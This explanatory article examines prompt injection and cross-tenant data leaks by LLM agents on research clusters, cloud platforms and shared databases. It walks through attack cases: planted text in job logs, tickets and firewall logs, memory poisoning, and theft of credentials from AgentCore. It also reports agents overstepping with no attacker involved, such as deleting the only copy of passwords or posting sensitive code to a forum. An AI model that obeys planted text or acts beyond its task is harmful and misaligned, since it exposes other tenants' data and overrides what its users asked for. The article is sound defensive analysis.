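# Prompt-driven misuse and cross-tenant data exposure by LLM agents with administrative access to shared computing systems

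## Agents with administrative access to shared systems

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with software tools. The model's output specifies an action, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input for the next round. Organisations now run such agents on shared computing systems, where the agents submit jobs, query databases and change settings. A *tenant* is a party sharing the system, such as a customer, project or research group, whose data and resources should stay separate from everyone else's.

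An agent has *administrative access* when its permissions reach beyond one tenant or allow changes to the shared system itself. This definition is broader than the everyday sense of "administrator". For example, a graduate student who belongs to two projects on a university cluster is not an administrator in the everyday sense, but an agent running under the student's account can read both projects' files, so one project's data can turn up in work done for the other. This outcome is called a *cross-tenant read*. It can happen by accident, or someone can cause it deliberately, because the agent's actions depend on the text it reads and many people can add to that text.

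### Three shared settings

A research cluster is a large group of computers shared by scientists at a university or laboratory. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) studied Harvard's cluster, which has more than 1,740 compute nodes and had 1,611 active users in under four weeks of July 2026. Users who run coding agents accounted for 55.8% of job submissions. People log in to a few shared machines, called login nodes, to edit code and prepare data. To run anything substantial, they submit a job to the scheduler and specify how many processors and how much memory and time it needs. The job waits in a queue, and its priority depends partly on how much computing its research group has already used. Login nodes and compute nodes read and write the same file systems. Most clusters in research environments use Slurm as their scheduler, according to *RASER*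 (2026).

The tenants on a cluster are research groups and their projects. According to *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), scheduler policy keeps them apart, together with file permissions and access control lists, which record who may open each file. The paper adds that sites build their storage more for speed and collaboration than for strict isolation, and that jobs from different users may run on the same node with a shared temporary directory. Some sites isolate users much more strictly. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) cites the MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre, which separates users' processes, files, network traffic and accelerators. However, separating users does not separate the projects of a scientist who works on several.

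A cloud account is rented space at a provider such as Amazon Web Services, where an organisation keeps databases, file stores, virtual machines, and the keys that connect them. Its tenants are usually teams or applications inside the organisation and, for a firm that hosts systems for clients, the clients as well. Access policies provide most of the separation between tenants. Each policy lists which identity, whether a person or a program, may perform which operation on which resource. Organisations often add network boundaries, and cautious ones give each tenant a separate account. Within a single account, tenants are separated only as finely as the policies specify, so a policy that covers "all databases" removes the separation between tenants' databases for whoever holds it.

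Among shared systems, the separation between customers is weakest in a software service that keeps their data in one database. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) is based on a system of this kind, in which the tenants are hotels. Bookings for many hotels are stored in the same tables, and a column in each row identifies the hotel. Typically, the calling program specifies the hotel it is acting for, the service checks that the caller has a right to that hotel's data, and a filter in the query excludes other hotels' rows. If a programmer forgets the filter, the query returns other hotels' rows without raising an error.

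### One tool call, from request to result

Agents act on all three kinds of system through *tool calls*, which are structured requests that the model writes and software outside the model carries out. A common standard for these calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) dates the latest version of MCP to 28 July 2026. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) divides MCP into three parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or code editor. A client inside the host handles messages to and from the server. The server, which may run on the same machine or a remote one, offers tools and executes them. Every tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it accepts.

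Suppose a manager of six hotels asks an agent for tonight's arrivals at one of them, and the service offers a tool that takes a hotel number and a date.

1. The host assembles the model's *context*, which is all the text the model will process: the operator's standing instructions, the manager's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls.
2. The model generates a request that names the tool and fills in a hotel number and a date.
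3. The client sends the request to the server. The host may first show it to the manager for approval, which the specification recommends but does not require.
4. The server receives the request along with a credential, for instance a signed token that proves the manager's login. Software attaches the credential; the model does not write it. The server checks the arguments, checks the hotel number against the credential, and runs the query.
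5. The rows travel back to the host, which adds them to the context, and the model generates again. The next output may be an answer for the manager or another call.

On a cluster, the tool is often a command shell, so the argument is a whole command line and the credential is the user's own login. A database tool can similarly accept a complete query as text, as one sample tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) does.

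The problem starts at step 2, where the model generates the hotel number. In a conventional booking program, the programmer's code determines which hotel number goes into the request, and an outsider who wants a different number has to change the code or steal a credential. With an agent, as Baig and colleagues put it, the values come from a probability distribution conditioned on everything in the context, including whatever the agent has retrieved. The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and the server in their own example does both, so their claim that no deterministic intermediary validates the arguments is too strong as a general statement. Such a check can establish that the hotel number has the right form and that the credential is allowed to see this hotel, but not whether the manager wanted this hotel.

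The newest version of the protocol sends somewhat more through the same channel. It removes sessions, so a server can no longer rely on the connection to keep track of what came before. Under the changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that needs continuity now issues an identifier, or handle, which the model copies from one call to the next as an ordinary tool argument. According to guidance on the Model Context Protocol site, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call that the caller is authorised to use the handle.

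### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means writing text that makes a model depart from the instructions its operator or user gave it. In *direct prompt injection*, the person using the agent types that text. For example, a hotel guest might try to get the booking assistant to show another guest's reservation. This works only if the assistant has permissions the guest lacks, because otherwise the guest could read the same data without it.

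In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read while working for somebody else, so the attacker never has to converse with the agent. The victim is the user, who may be trustworthy. Baig and colleagues mention inbound email, support tickets and a supplier's PDF as carriers. Zheng and colleagues consider code and package downloads the realistic route on clusters, since a coding agent fetches and reads READMEs and setup scripts as part of its normal job. Malicious text can also reach an agent on a cluster without an outside download. Li observes that a file in a common directory can hold the text until a later agent opens it, and the person who wrote it need not be logged in at the time.

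Keeping untrusted text away from the agent would prevent it from doing much of this work. An agent that diagnoses a failed job, for example, has to read the job's output because the evidence is there.

### The confused deputy

The underlying pattern is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's staff had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory, SYSX, so that it could record usage statistics there. SYSX also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX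 and opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the customer's behalf. A privileged program that does this is called a *confused deputy*. Hardy traced the confusion to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own licence, and no way to state which applied to a given write. He also examined possible patches. Refusing file names in other directories would have blocked customers who had good reasons to send output there, and banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

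Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A customer could have given the compiler a capability for the output file but not one for the billing file, because the customer never held one. A hotel number in a tool call is only a name that anybody can write down, and the server checks it against whatever authority the agent has. The agent is therefore in the same position as the compiler. The analogy is good but not exact, because Hardy's compiler did the same thing with the same input every time, whereas the agent is what Baig and colleagues call a "stochastic deputy", whose choices vary and respond to the text it reads.

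### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two design rules from the 1970s, *least privilege* and *complete mediation*, apply directly to agents with administrative access. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency with the idea that every program should have "the least privilege necessary to get its job done". Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed least privilege alongside complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They valued least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, and noted that complete mediation depends on a reliable way to identify the source of every request.

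Least privilege and complete mediation are both harder to apply when the program is an agent. An account holder may need permissions for several years of research on several projects, while an agent's task may involve only a single log file, so permissions that suit the person are far too wide for the task. A cluster can also check every file access an agent makes and correctly attribute it to the student's account, but this doesn't help much because the account is the same whether the student asked for the file or the agent followed instructions planted in a log.

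### Why agents hold broad permissions

The simplest reason agents have such access is that they inherit it from their users. When a user starts an agent from a terminal, the operating system treats it like any other program the user starts. Li and colleagues report that the agent inherits the user's login tickets, SSH keys for reaching other machines, and right to submit jobs. At Harvard, agents and people use the same accounts, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer which activity came from agents by tracing each process back to the program that launched it. Add-ons that users install for their agents also run under the user's identity.

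Purpose-built frameworks also often give the agent its operator's access to the scheduler. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) names several that do this and concentrate on what the agent can accomplish, among them Academy and URSA. Convenience is a reason to extend an agent's access to more systems. The service in *Diamond Agent* (2026) lets one agent operate several supercomputers as a single workspace, with checks on feasibility and credit before it places a job, so a scientist with accounts at three centres doesn't have to run and maintain three agents.

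Agents that belong to a service rather than a person usually run under a *service account*, an identity created for software. If the agent answers questions for all customers, the easy setup is to give one service account read access to all customers' data and have the application work out which customer is asking. Direct injection is most dangerous with this setup because the user has much less authority than the agent.

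Cloud platforms can also give a program broad access through a default role. When a developer deploys a program without choosing its permissions, the platform may attach a ready-made set. These defaults tend to be broad because a missing permission can make a program fail on its first run, which leads to complaints, while excess permissions cause no visible problem. How broad they are varies between platforms and changes over time.

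### Entitlement and task scope

An account's *entitlement* is the set of tenants and resources it is allowed to reach. The *task scope* is the part of that set the current job needs. Access beyond the task scope is often harmless in a conventional program, because the code fixes which part of the entitlement each operation uses. An agent decides what to access as it runs, so any tenant or resource that its account can reach but the task doesn't need is exposed to misuse.

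| Setting | Task | Task scope | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research cluster | Find out why a job in project A failed | The job's script and logs | All files of projects A and B, and every queue open to the user |
| Cloud account | Restart one stalled service | That service and its logs | Every service that the agent's role covers |
| Shared database | List tonight's arrivals at one hotel | One hotel's bookings for one date | All bookings at the manager's six hotels |

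The cluster row follows an example from Li. Suppose text planted in the log makes the debugging agent open project B's files or submit a job that has nothing to do with the failure. The cluster's own records may then contain nothing but permitted activity, because the user belongs to both projects. The agent has crossed a boundary implied by the request to debug one job, but conventional cluster controls have no place to store that boundary.

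Baig and colleagues describe the database case using *E(p)*, the set of tenants that account *p* may reach. The service grants any request for a tenant in *E(p)*, so if injected text can determine which tenant the agent names, one successful injection exposes the data of every tenant in *E(p)*, whichever one the user was working in. When the six-hotel manager asked about one hotel, the other five were also within reach. In the system Baig and colleagues studied, most accounts cover few hotels and the large entitlements belong to operators of whole portfolios, so the risk is concentrated in a small number of accounts. If an account covers only one hotel, an injection could still leak or damage that hotel's data, but it could not reach any other tenant as long as the service's own checks hold.

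## How text in a prompt leads to an unauthorised action

Text in a prompt can steer an agent because a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read. Database queries written in SQL can have a similar weakness, but programmers can prevent it by passing a customer's input as a parameter, which the database engine never runs as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. In his example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's screening model to approve the application, and the model may do so. He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" and writes that designers should assume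 an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do.

Nobody can tell from an action alone whether it was authorised. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use the example of deleting a file, which is housekeeping if the user asked for it and sabotage if a web page did. They count an action as secure only if four conditions hold when the agent takes it:

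- *Task alignment*: the agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorised.
- *Action alignment*: the action serves that objective.
- *Source authorisation*: the instruction behind the action came from an authenticated source.
- *Data isolation*: the resulting flow of information respects everyone's permissions.

Checking source authorisation requires knowing which passage in the context caused the action. Siu and colleagues treat this knowledge as an ideal that real systems can only approximate, because the cause must be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

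The text that leads to an unauthorised action can come from an outsider, a malicious tenant or the authorised user. An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker involved. These four threat models differ in what the attacker, if there is one, can do and in whether the action breaks a rule that existing access controls enforce.

### An outsider whose content the agent reads

An outside attacker needs no account on the shared system. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of an agent that people control through instant messages, describes an attacker who can only plant text in web pages, files or the replies of other services. This attacker cannot break the system's cryptographic logins or look inside the model while it runs. Siu and colleagues add that attackers usually cannot see other users' private data or the exact security rules. However, attackers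 may know the standing instructions of an open-source agent, and they can refine an attack by watching what the agent does.

According to Siu and colleagues, an indirect injection breaks two conditions because the instruction comes from an unauthorised source and the action doesn't serve the user's task. The second condition matters for coding agents because a README that explains how to install a package is also an instruction from an unauthenticated source, but following it is usually what the user wants. The rule that all four conditions must hold would classify an agent that follows the README as insecure too, so a site could hardly enforce the rule as written.

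The outsider can also act through an agent that never read the planted text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user authorises one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service makes the payment. The service identified its caller correctly but had no way to detect that an email had prompted the call.

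Planted text can also outlast the session. Deng and colleagues put an invented rule into an agent's long-term memory, and the agent kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. They treat the author of a doctored plug-in as a separate attacker, because a plug-in can run its own code as well as supply text.

### A malicious tenant

A malicious tenant has a legitimate account on the shared system and types to the agent directly. Deng and colleagues describe a user who tries to break out of an isolated session to reach other tenants' memory or run commands on the underlying system. This user can try one wording after another and read every reply. Baig and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who has a valid low-privilege login and can also bypass the agent by sending handmade requests straight to the tool server. They assume this attacker cannot forge the identity provider's signatures,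 obtain the database password, run code on the server or change its source.

If the retrieval software doesn't check who is asking, a user can get another tenant's documents just by asking for them, without any trickery. This is an ordinary access control failure, even though the request goes through an agent. *Securing the Agent* (2026) sets up three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. The test includes 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asks for another's documents, compared with only 90 attempts at prompt injection.

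The idea of a confused deputy fits this threat model best. The formal definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) requires that the user lack the privilege that the deputy exercises at the user's request. A malicious tenant who gets a support agent to disclose another tenant's records meets this definition. So does an outsider who plants text for the agent to read, if planted text counts as a request.

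### An authorised user who asks for more than the task allows

That definition doesn't apply here, because the user does hold the privilege. Baig and colleagues tested a case in which a manager who is entitled to several hotels is working in one. The manager tells the agent that a cross-property comparison is under way and asks for the same figures from a second hotel. Such a user can reach everything the account is entitled to and give a believable reason for each request, but can't go beyond that entitlement as long as the service's checks work. Gaire and colleagues likewise list insiders who use overly broad tools to access confidential company data.

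Baig and colleagues count the second hotel's figures as a leak, which is debatable because the manager could have opened those bookings without the agent and nothing in the request marks it as improper. The label fits better where a contract or data-protection rule limits the purposes for which the manager may look at each hotel's records, or where the operator has told the agent to stay within one hotel. In the latter case, Siu and colleagues would call the request a direct prompt injection, since the user's text conflicts with higher-ranking instructions. Either way, the service needs information about the manager's job that the manager's login doesn't contain.

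### No attacker at all

An agent can also go beyond its task because the request was vague or an extra step looked useful. Deng and colleagues describe an agent that began with a basic security check on a machine, then changed the firewall and restarted services until nobody could reach the machine, although each step was defensible by itself.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured this kind of overreach. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions and built 286 test tasks from them. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, but doesn't authorise it to post there. In one run, the agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then reported the correct fix. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models in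 three agent frameworks. Extra reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate.

On controlled pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under malicious injections. Even a perfect filter for malicious text would not have prevented the oversteps under ordinary pressures. These percentages do not show how often agents overstep in everyday work, because the tasks were based on known failures and the test environment deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible. However, an agent with administrative access has similar technical freedom, because its account permits much more than its task requires.

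Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Overeager Coding Agents* that whether an agent oversteps depends largely on whether the user states the limits of the task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up a directory that contains junk, project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted everything. Across paired scenarios, its rate of overreach was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the user had authorised and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement.

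The benchmark counts an action as overeager if it lies outside the authorised set and either changes something or reads from a prepared list of sensitive places, such as login keys and command histories. On a shared system, it can therefore miss the simplest kind of cross-tenant read, in which an agent opens another project's ordinary result files, unless someone has put those files on the list.

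An agent can leak one party's data to another even when every tool call it makes is proper. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one agent serving several parties within a single context window. The model has no reliable record of which information belongs to whom, so one party's data can turn up in an answer to another. The paper cites Mireshghallah and colleagues, who found leakage rates of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings of several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions in the prompt.

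### Li's hijacked authorised agent

In a July 2026 position paper, Li examines what the outsider's attack means for a research cluster. He calls an agent *hijacked* when content it encounters in ordinary operation causes it to act outside its assigned task, even though its account and tool settings permit each action. His full term is *hijacked authorised agent*, because the agent's credentials are genuine throughout.

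His assumptions favour the defender. The user launched the agent legitimately and for a specific task, the agent's access is correctly set up, and the scheduler and the rest of the control software are trustworthy. The attacker has no root access, meaning unrestricted control of a machine, and cannot alter the model. All the attacker can do is influence something that the agent will read, execute or receive. Li wants every study to name that foothold, since an attack that begins with stolen administrator rights only demonstrates a conventional security failure. He distinguishes five:

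| Attacker's foothold | Where it occurs on a cluster |
|---|---|
| Influence over a scientific file | Simulation logs, metadata fields, READMEs, result files |
| Influence over the scheduler's output | A job's output and error messages, diagnostics, accounting notes |
| Control of a tool's description or output | Build helpers, file converters, software modules, MCP servers |
| Write access to shared storage or a shared node | Scratch space, caches, collaboration directories |
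| Control of another agent | Messages between agents, intermediate files |

Li also sorts the dangers into five *attack surfaces*, according to where the text enters and what the redirected agent can then affect.

**Shared file systems.** An attacker can plant text in a shared directory, as described earlier. A later paper by Li and colleagues, which proposes a monitoring system called AEGIS, adds that the attacker may need no access to the victim's project, only a job that runs on the same node and can write to the node's temporary directory.

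An agent that reads a failed job's output can usually run the scheduler's commands too. A prompt injection in that output can use up the research group's computing allocation by making the agent submit jobs, enlarge them or resubmit them repeatedly, which harms the group even if no data leaks.

Li cites a study by Shi and colleagues in which a crafted tool description steered an agent towards the attacker's tool. On a cluster, a software module's description could influence the agent before the module runs.

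**Cross-project leakage.** Injected text leads the agent to read another of the user's projects and disclose what it finds.

An unauthorised action can be split across several agents. For example, one agent writes a file, another reads protected data, and a third sends its context to an approved model provider. A reviewer who checks each agent's log separately may find nothing odd.

The list mixes entry routes with an outcome, cross-project leakage, which text entering by any of those routes could produce. A site using the list to plan its defences would need to check whether each route could expose another project's files.

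In Li's central case, an agent debugs a failed job in project A for a user who also belongs to project B. Someone who can influence the job's log has planted a passage in it that leads the model to treat project B's files as part of the problem, and the model's next output is a command to read one of them. The operating system opens the file because the user is a member of project B. The file's contents then enter the context, which already contains everything the agent has read about project A.

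The attacker has gained nothing yet, because the data is still inside the user's session. In Li and colleagues' account, it leaves through an otherwise approved channel. If the attacker is a colleague in project A with no rights in B, the simplest channel would be a diagnostic report that the agent saves in A's shared directory. Li and colleagues place more emphasis on the agent's encrypted traffic to its model provider, which the site allows but cannot read. Sending project B's data that way discloses it to the provider, but the attacker in their threat model does not control the provider and sees only the timing and volume of the traffic. The attacker would still need a further step to obtain the data.

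### What the usual controls record

None of the controls that a cluster already runs would flag the read of project B as a hijack. Li compares six of them:

| Control | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login and single sign-on | Who the user is | Whether the action came from the user's request or from planted text |
| File permissions and access zones | What the account may open | Whether the current task needs it |
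| Scheduler accounting and quotas | How much computing the account used | Whether the user asked for that computing |
| Separation between users | That one user's files, processes and traffic are closed to others | A redirection inside one user's own session |
| File and network auditing | What data moved over the channels under watch | Disclosure over an approved channel, such as a request to the model provider |
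| Logs of the agent's actions | What the agent did | Whether the task or the planted text led to it |

The first four controls apply to accounts and users, while the boundary in the project A case is defined by a task. The last two record events but not the reasons for them. Li concludes that investigators cannot later reconstruct the intended task from accounting records, access lists or network rules unless the agent's own software recorded the task and linked subsequent actions to it.

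"Misses" is a little too strong for some rows of the table. A quota can't recognise a hijacked agent, but it limits the resources the agent can use. A file audit would show that an agent working on project A had opened project B, and a person who knew about the debugging request might well find that strange. Li agrees that the controls reduce risk, but he doesn't measure how often an attack would get past them, so the table rests on reasoning about what information each control has.

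### The stochastic deputy and its reach

Baig and colleagues, writing in September 2026 about databases, arrive at the same gap from the side of the program that makes the request. They call a deputy *stochastic* when three conditions hold:

1. **Delegated authority.** It has authority over more resources than the request in front of it concerns, and it selects which to use.
2. **Non-deterministic selection.** Nothing guarantees that the selection is correct, and identical inputs may produce different selections.
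3. **Channel confusion.** Instructions and data reach it by the same channel, so anyone who can place text where it reads can compete with the instructions of the person it serves.

The second condition limits what testing can establish. A hundred clean trials suggest that failures are rare but cannot rule out a failure on the next one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also lists unpredictability and planted content among the differences between agents and Hardy's compiler. It adds that authority now passes through a chain of people, operators, sub-agents and services, as in the invoice example.

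Channel confusion, the third condition, defeats any remedy that relies on the agent to pick correctly among several authorities it already holds. But an agent that holds only an unforgeable reference to one tenant, of the kind Hardy proposed, and no other authority cannot open a second tenant's data, however badly the text misleads it. Baig and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that the third condition defeats the classical remedies for confused deputies, including unforgeable references. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe their own design, which removes the choice of tenant from the tool, as a version of Hardy's approach.

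For a shared database, the consequence is the exposure described earlier: one successful injection can reach every tenant in the entitlement *E(p)*. If Rows(*t*) stands for the records of tenant *t*, the records within reach of account *p* are

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃<sub>*t* ∈ *E(p)*</sub> Rows(*t*)

where the sign ⋃ pools the records of all those tenants.

Suppose an operator is authorised to access 40 tenants, each with 5,000 records, and is working in one of them. The task involves at most 5,000 records, but a successful injection puts 40 × 5,000 = 200,000 within reach, including 195,000 that belong to tenants unrelated to the task. This calculation doesn't account for how likely an injection is. The result is also an upper limit, because the agent still has to make the calls, and a limit on rows per call or calls per session would reduce the number of records exposed.

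A shared service account widens the gap. If the account in the invented example covers 1,000 such tenants, a malicious tenant entitled to 5,000 records is prompting an agent that can access five million.

The formula also shows a limit of *scope confinement*, the security goal that Baig and colleagues set. The goal requires every row returned in a session to belong to some tenant in *E(p)*, which is the same set of records the formula describes. A system could therefore meet the goal and still disclose all 200,000 records. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the goal confines reads to the entitlement and not necessarily to the session's tenant, so restricting the agent to one tenant requires a further control.

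### Leaks in which the agent decides nothing

Some cross-tenant reads on systems with agents are not caused by the agent's choices. Baig and colleagues describe one caused by reusing database connections. Opening a connection is slow, so services often keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. If a connection still has the previous user's tenant setting, the next user gets the previous user's data, even though every query is correct and the audit trail shows nothing wrong.

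In the hotel database, hotels share a registry of guests, so a booking at one hotel may point to a guest record that a different hotel created. A query that filters the bookings by hotel but doesn't filter the guest table will return that other hotel's record. An agent that requests data for the correct hotel could therefore still receive contact details from another hotel's records. In the worst relationship audited, 15.72% of rows crossed a tenant boundary in this way.

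*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its tests, between attack prompts and two other routes of exposure: the credentials of the database that stores documents for retrieval, and logs that tenants share. Each tenant has a separate model instance loaded with its own confidential documents, and the paper reports that no attack prompt extracted another tenant's data. That result is unsurprising given the separate instances, which would do little to protect a log file that collects every tenant's prompts.

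Shared caches in model serving also belong to this group. A server that runs one model for many customers can save the intermediate results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. If customers share the cache, one of them can infer from a faster reply that someone else recently sent the same opening. If the server also stores complete answers and labels them incorrectly, it could send one customer's answer to another. Li excludes side channels in graphics processors from his threat model, and Deng and colleagues exclude hardware side channels from theirs. The remedies are changes to the serving software, such as giving each tenant a separate cache. Checking the agent's tool calls would not help, because these leaks happen without a tool call.

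## Incidents and measurements on shared systems

Most public evidence about agents misusing shared systems comes from security firms that attacked a test system and published the result. Some thefts from October and November 2026 are also well documented, but those attackers ran their own agents and did not need to hijack a victim's. Many of the firms sell protection for agents, so their estimates of how many companies are at risk deserve some suspicion. Their technical findings are more reliable, since vendors often changed the affected products after learning of them.

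### Isolation faults that need no malicious prompt

In May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server through which customers' AI applications could read and update their projects. In June the company discovered a fault in the server that could show one organisation's data to users at other organisations. No attacker was involved. Asana took the server offline, corrected the fault and notified roughly 1,000 customers whose data might have reached someone else. That figure may include customers whose data nobody read.

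A flaw in the official TypeScript software development kit for MCP servers, which developers often use, could send an answer to the wrong customer (CVE-2026-25536). The flaw appeared when a developer let several clients share one server object. Each client numbers its own requests, so two clients could easily be waiting for answers to requests with the same number, and the shared object could mix them up. The maintainers fixed this in version 1.26.0, which raises an error when a developer tries to share the object unsafely. The published flaw is evidence that leaks were possible, but not that any occurred. On an affected server, a leak required only that two customers use the service at the same time.

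A third fault could have exposed one AWS customer's source code to another. The MCP server for AWS Security Agent, which scans a customer's code, uploaded the code to a storage container whose name was based on the customer's account number. According to a bulletin from AWS (2026), the server did not verify that the customer owned the container. It treated the name as proof of ownership, which is the problem Hardy described. A stranger who knew the account number could register the name first and receive the code, along with any credentials in it. AWS added the missing check in version 0.2.0, but upgrading does not recover a name that a stranger has already registered, so customers also have to check who owns their container.

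Amazon Quick, AWS's service for business analysis and AI agents, checked permissions for chat agents only in its user interface. Jason Kao, the founder of Fog Security, set an account's permissions to deny all use of chat agents, then signed in as an ordinary user and sent a question about mangoes directly to the service behind the interface, and the agent answered. Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026) also reports that AWS's general access policies have no effect on Quick's chat agents, so administrators had no other way to block them.

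Kao reported the fault on 4 March 2026, and AWS had fixed it everywhere by 12 March. AWS rated its severity as "none" and did not notify customers, which Kao thinks was wrong. He did not demonstrate access to another customer's account, so the case is a weak example of cross-tenant exposure. But a company that had told its auditors the agents were off would find a rating of "none" hard to accept.

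### Injection through shared records

In November 2025 AppOmni, a security firm, demonstrated an indirect prompt injection on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for IT and personnel requests. A user with few permissions wrote instructions into a field of a record. When a more privileged employee asked an agent to work on the record, the agent followed those instructions and called a second agent with more powerful tools. The second agent ran with the permissions of the employee who had started the session, so it could read or change records that the author of the instructions could not access.

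The recruitment step depended on default settings that let agents on the same team discover one another. AppOmni reported that the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed, and it clarified its documentation.

That reply is accurate in a narrow sense. The second agent used permissions that the employee had, and an administrator can put agents on separate teams or require a person to approve their actions. But a low-privileged colleague requested the action, not the employee. A customer who relied on the defaults would probably not have guessed that anyone who can write a ticket can instruct the agents of everyone who reads it.

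An outsider with no account can exploit the same arrangement if the agent reads logs. Tenet Security presented an attack it calls Ghostjacking at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026. One version uses Cloudflare's firewall, which filters web traffic for the company's customers. This version depends on the firewall blocking a hostile request, because the firewall then copies the request's text word for word into a log. An analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, the agent mistakes the planted text for a genuine finding, rewrites the records that direct the customer's web traffic and email, and reports the issue as resolved.

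Tenet found similar openings in two services that collect error reports:

- **Datadog.** Websites use a key to send error data to Datadog, and the key is routinely public because it sits in the part of the site that visitors' browsers load. Anyone with the key can plant a false urgent alert for an engineer's agent to read. Tenet found more than 2,700 such keys.
- **Sentry.** Sentry has its own AI system, Seer, which analyses error reports. Seer repeated the attacker's false report and false remedy as its own conclusion, and a coding agent that trusted Seer ran the malicious code.

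The Sentry case is the more worrying of the two for anyone who plans to have one model check what another model reads, because Seer passed the attack on and made it appear to come from a more trustworthy source.

The Cloudflare attack succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code in the setup that Cloudflare recommends. A demonstration against one agent doesn't support Infosecurity Magazine's opening claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. The figures given with that claim are the shares of those companies that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). A company is exposed only if it also lets an agent read the logs and act on what it finds. Nobody has published a count of the companies that do both.

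### Over-broad platform permissions

In the ServiceNow and Cloudflare cases, the attacker acted with the permissions of whoever was using the agent. On a cloud platform, the attacker can sometimes steal the agent's own credentials and use them elsewhere, and the damage then depends on what the agent's role allows.

Zenity Labs, another security firm, published the most detailed demonstration, *AgentCorruption*, on 8 October 2026. It concerns Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. Each agent on the platform runs in its own small virtual machine, where a metadata service issues temporary credentials for the agent's role (Cornelißen, 2026). The researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests, then asked it in the chat to fetch the credentials and send them to a server they controlled. It did, and so did an agent with a command shell.

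The virtual machine could not contain the damage, because the credentials also worked outside it. The default role covered every AgentCore resource in the same account and region, so one agent that the public could chat with gave access to all the others:

| What the default role permitted | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| Listing the platform's logs | Found every agent and every memory store in the region |
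| Reading all stored software images | Downloaded other agents' source code |
| Calling any agent | Used internal agents that outsiders were never supposed to reach |
| Listing users, sessions and events | Read the private conversations of all users |
| Creating and deleting events | Altered conversation histories and long-term memory |
| Reading stored secrets | Retrieved keys and login secrets for connected services |

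Cornelißen considers the memory changes the worst part. The researchers added instructions to other agents' long-term memory that made those agents fetch new instructions from an outside address before every answer. Unlike stolen credentials, which expire after some hours, a false memory stays, and users keep talking to what looks like their company's own agent.

All this happened inside the researchers' test environment and stayed within one AWS account. It removed the separation between agents in that account, which is serious for a company that runs agents for several departments or clients in the same account and region. It would not have let one AWS customer read another's data.

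Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the breadth of the default role on 12 January 2026. By 14 February, all newly deployed AgentCore agents used a newer version of the metadata service, which makes the credentials harder to obtain. AWS closed the credentials report in April with the label "informative". Zenity found the default role unchanged on 22 June and much narrower on 29 September, when it no longer permitted calling other agents, reading private conversations or retrieving stored secrets. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, the problem lasted until at least September, but Zenity knows only that AWS changed the role between its two checks.

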